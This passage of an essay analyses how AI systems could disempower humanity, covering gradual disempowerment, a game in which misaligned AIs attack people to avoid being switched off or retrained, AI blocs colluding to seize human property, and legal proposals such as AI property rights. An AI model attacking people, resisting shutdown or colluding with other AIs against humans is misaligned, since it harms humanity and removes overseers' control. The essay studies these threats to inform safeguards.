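People could notice all this and still fail to stop it. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem for a time, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. A country that refused to automate would protect its citizens' influence at home but lose influence abroad. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies, including AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

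Shulman's reply works less well here than against the Production Web. A government has a clear reason to act if it hears that everyone will soon die, but it may welcome the news that its voters will be less important in 20 years. Aligned AIs would help only if they also worked for the voters, and if the voters acted on the AIs' advice while they still had some power.

The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption of uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled while AIs still needed people to run factories and armies, people would keep much of their influence. Critch has become more worried. In 2021 he gave at least a 10% chance that a race to give up control would cause human extinction this century. In a 2024 essay quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gave a 50% chance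 that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

### Whether trade would keep the peace

Humans might not need influence over AIs if the AIs had good reasons to leave people alone. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think the law could give AIs such reasons. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from a game in which people and misaligned AIs of roughly human ability each choose whether to attack. For people, attacking includes switching the AIs off or retraining them, which the AIs' owners are legally entitled to do.

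| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People hold back** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect their owners to switch them off. Promising not to switch them off wouldn't help much either. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, asks why people wouldn't discard such a promise once keeping it went against their interests.

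Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. A contract between humans and AIs not to exterminate each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it, but courts can enforce small contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each deal leaves both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of many future deals makes peace more valuable than victory. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them.

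To see how much trade is needed, suppose that it adds T to what each side gets if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 3,000 + T. This is better than a successful surprise attack only if T is more than 2,000. Even then, a side that expects an attack should still attack first. If it believes that the other side will hold back with probability q, it should hold back too when

q × (3,000 + T) > q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000, or equivalently q > 1,000 / (T − 1,000).

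| Value of trade to each side (T) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2,000 or less | No level is enough |
| 3,000 | above 50% |
| 6,000 | above 20% |
| 11,000 | above 10% |

Trade makes peace possible if both sides gain from it, and if they gain enough, they will choose peace even when they are suspicious of each other. But if the AIs gain nothing from dealing with people, attacking remains their best choice, and people who understand this will want to attack first.

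Salib and Goldstein argue that people would have something to sell for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can do 100 units of research or ten repairs in an hour, and a person can do one unit of research or one repair. The AI is better at both, but each repair it does means giving up ten units of research. Trading a person five units of research for a repair would benefit both of them.

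This guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If the AI can cheaply build another machine to do repairs, it will pay a person no more than that machine costs to run, which may be less than the person's food costs. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered a future in which AIs multiply until people can't afford basic necessities and may be too weak to defend their property. Salib and Goldstein accept that extremely powerful AIs might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them, and their proposal is for the period before AIs become that powerful.

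It also conflicts with a proposal in *Gradual Disempowerment* to restrict AIs' ownership of assets. Owning property gives AIs a reason to keep the peace, but it also lets them accumulate more resources than people have. Salib and Goldstein think the first effect would usually be stronger. But their game treats all AIs as a single player, and AIs in several blocs could get most of what they wanted by trading with one another rather than with people.

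### Whether AIs would keep human property law

AIs that needed nothing from people might still need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson has argued for years that this need could protect people. If people and AIs live under the same property law, an AI that robs people also weakens the law that protects it from other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and the computers they need to exist, and argues that many separate AIs in different jurisdictions would hold one another to the contract.

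Retired people show how such a system can protect the weak. Most do no paid work and could not defend their savings by force, yet banks and governments honour their claims. A state that seized pensions would frighten other savers. But retired people also vote, and workers expect to retire. AIs do not expect to become human, but they might expect newer AIs to overtake them, which would give them some reason to support a law protecting obsolete owners.

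The main objection is that the strong can agree on a law that protects only themselves. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled, in Johnson v. M'Intosh, that Native American nations could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. American settlers went on enforcing property rights against one another while their government took most of the land those nations still held. Salib and Goldstein expect law to be stable partly because changing it means coordinating millions of people, which is slow and difficult. A few AIs that negotiate in seconds would not have this problem.

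### Three blocs and their human owners

Suppose three AI-run blocs are at peace and each operates 100 units of resources. In each bloc, the AIs own 70 units and people own 30. People do no work and have no army. All assets earn 10% a year, the AIs reinvest everything they earn, and at first the blocs honour every human claim. People's share of the 300 units then depends on how much of their income they spend:

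| Part of their income that people spend | People's share at the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 6% |
| Half | 30% | 14% |
| A tenth | 30% | 26% |
| None | 30% | 30% |

People who spend all their income still receive nine units a year, but the economy is now five times as large. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people remain comfortable while losing their say in what the economy does. It can become absolute if the price of land and energy has risen as fast as the economy, because nine units will then buy only a fifth as much of either. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

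The bottom half of the table supports Christiano's reply that thrifty owners lose their share very slowly. He estimated that somebody who saved 95% of their income while everyone else saved 99% would lose about half their share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. But only people who are already rich can live on 5% of their income, and people who own nothing at the start have no income to save.

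All of this assumes that the blocs keep paying. If one bloc seized the 30 units that people own in its territory, the others might conclude that it would break its agreements with them too. If peaceful dealings with the other blocs are worth 100 units to it, seizing people's property would be a mistake when the chance of losing those dealings is above 30%. Hanson's argument should work this way, and it could protect people against a bloc acting alone.

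A balance among AIs doesn't protect people if all three blocs agree in advance to transfer people's property to the AIs. Each bloc would gain 30 units, so the balance of power would not change. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a weak bloc could survive because stronger ones needed its help against a rival, but people without any force have no such help to offer.

People would be better off if one of the three blocs had aligned AIs. That bloc would go on honouring people's claims to the 30 units in its territory, so they would keep a third of their property unless the other two blocs attacked it. To save the rest, it would have to be willing and strong enough to punish the other two. If it spent heavily on protecting people while its rivals invested everything, it would grow more slowly, a handicap that Carlsmith feared good values would face.

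If no bloc had aligned AIs, people would need to control something the blocs could not easily replace. For example, if human officials signed the weekly chip permits Buterin proposed, the blocs could not safely leave people out of a settlement until they had removed the permit locks from their chips or built chips without them. People could also hold their property in the same investment funds and under the same courts as the AIs' property, so that cancelling human claims would cast doubt on AI claims too. Capable AIs could probably separate the two eventually, but the effort and the risk of disputes among themselves might outweigh the gain, particularly if human claims were a small part of the total.

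The claims would also have to cover what people need to live. A right to land, food and energy would protect people against rising prices better than a fixed sum of money, and a share for everyone would protect those who start with nothing. People could bargain for these terms while the blocs still relied on human workers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Once the blocs no longer needed them, people would depend on the protections they had already secured, or on the AIs' goodwill.
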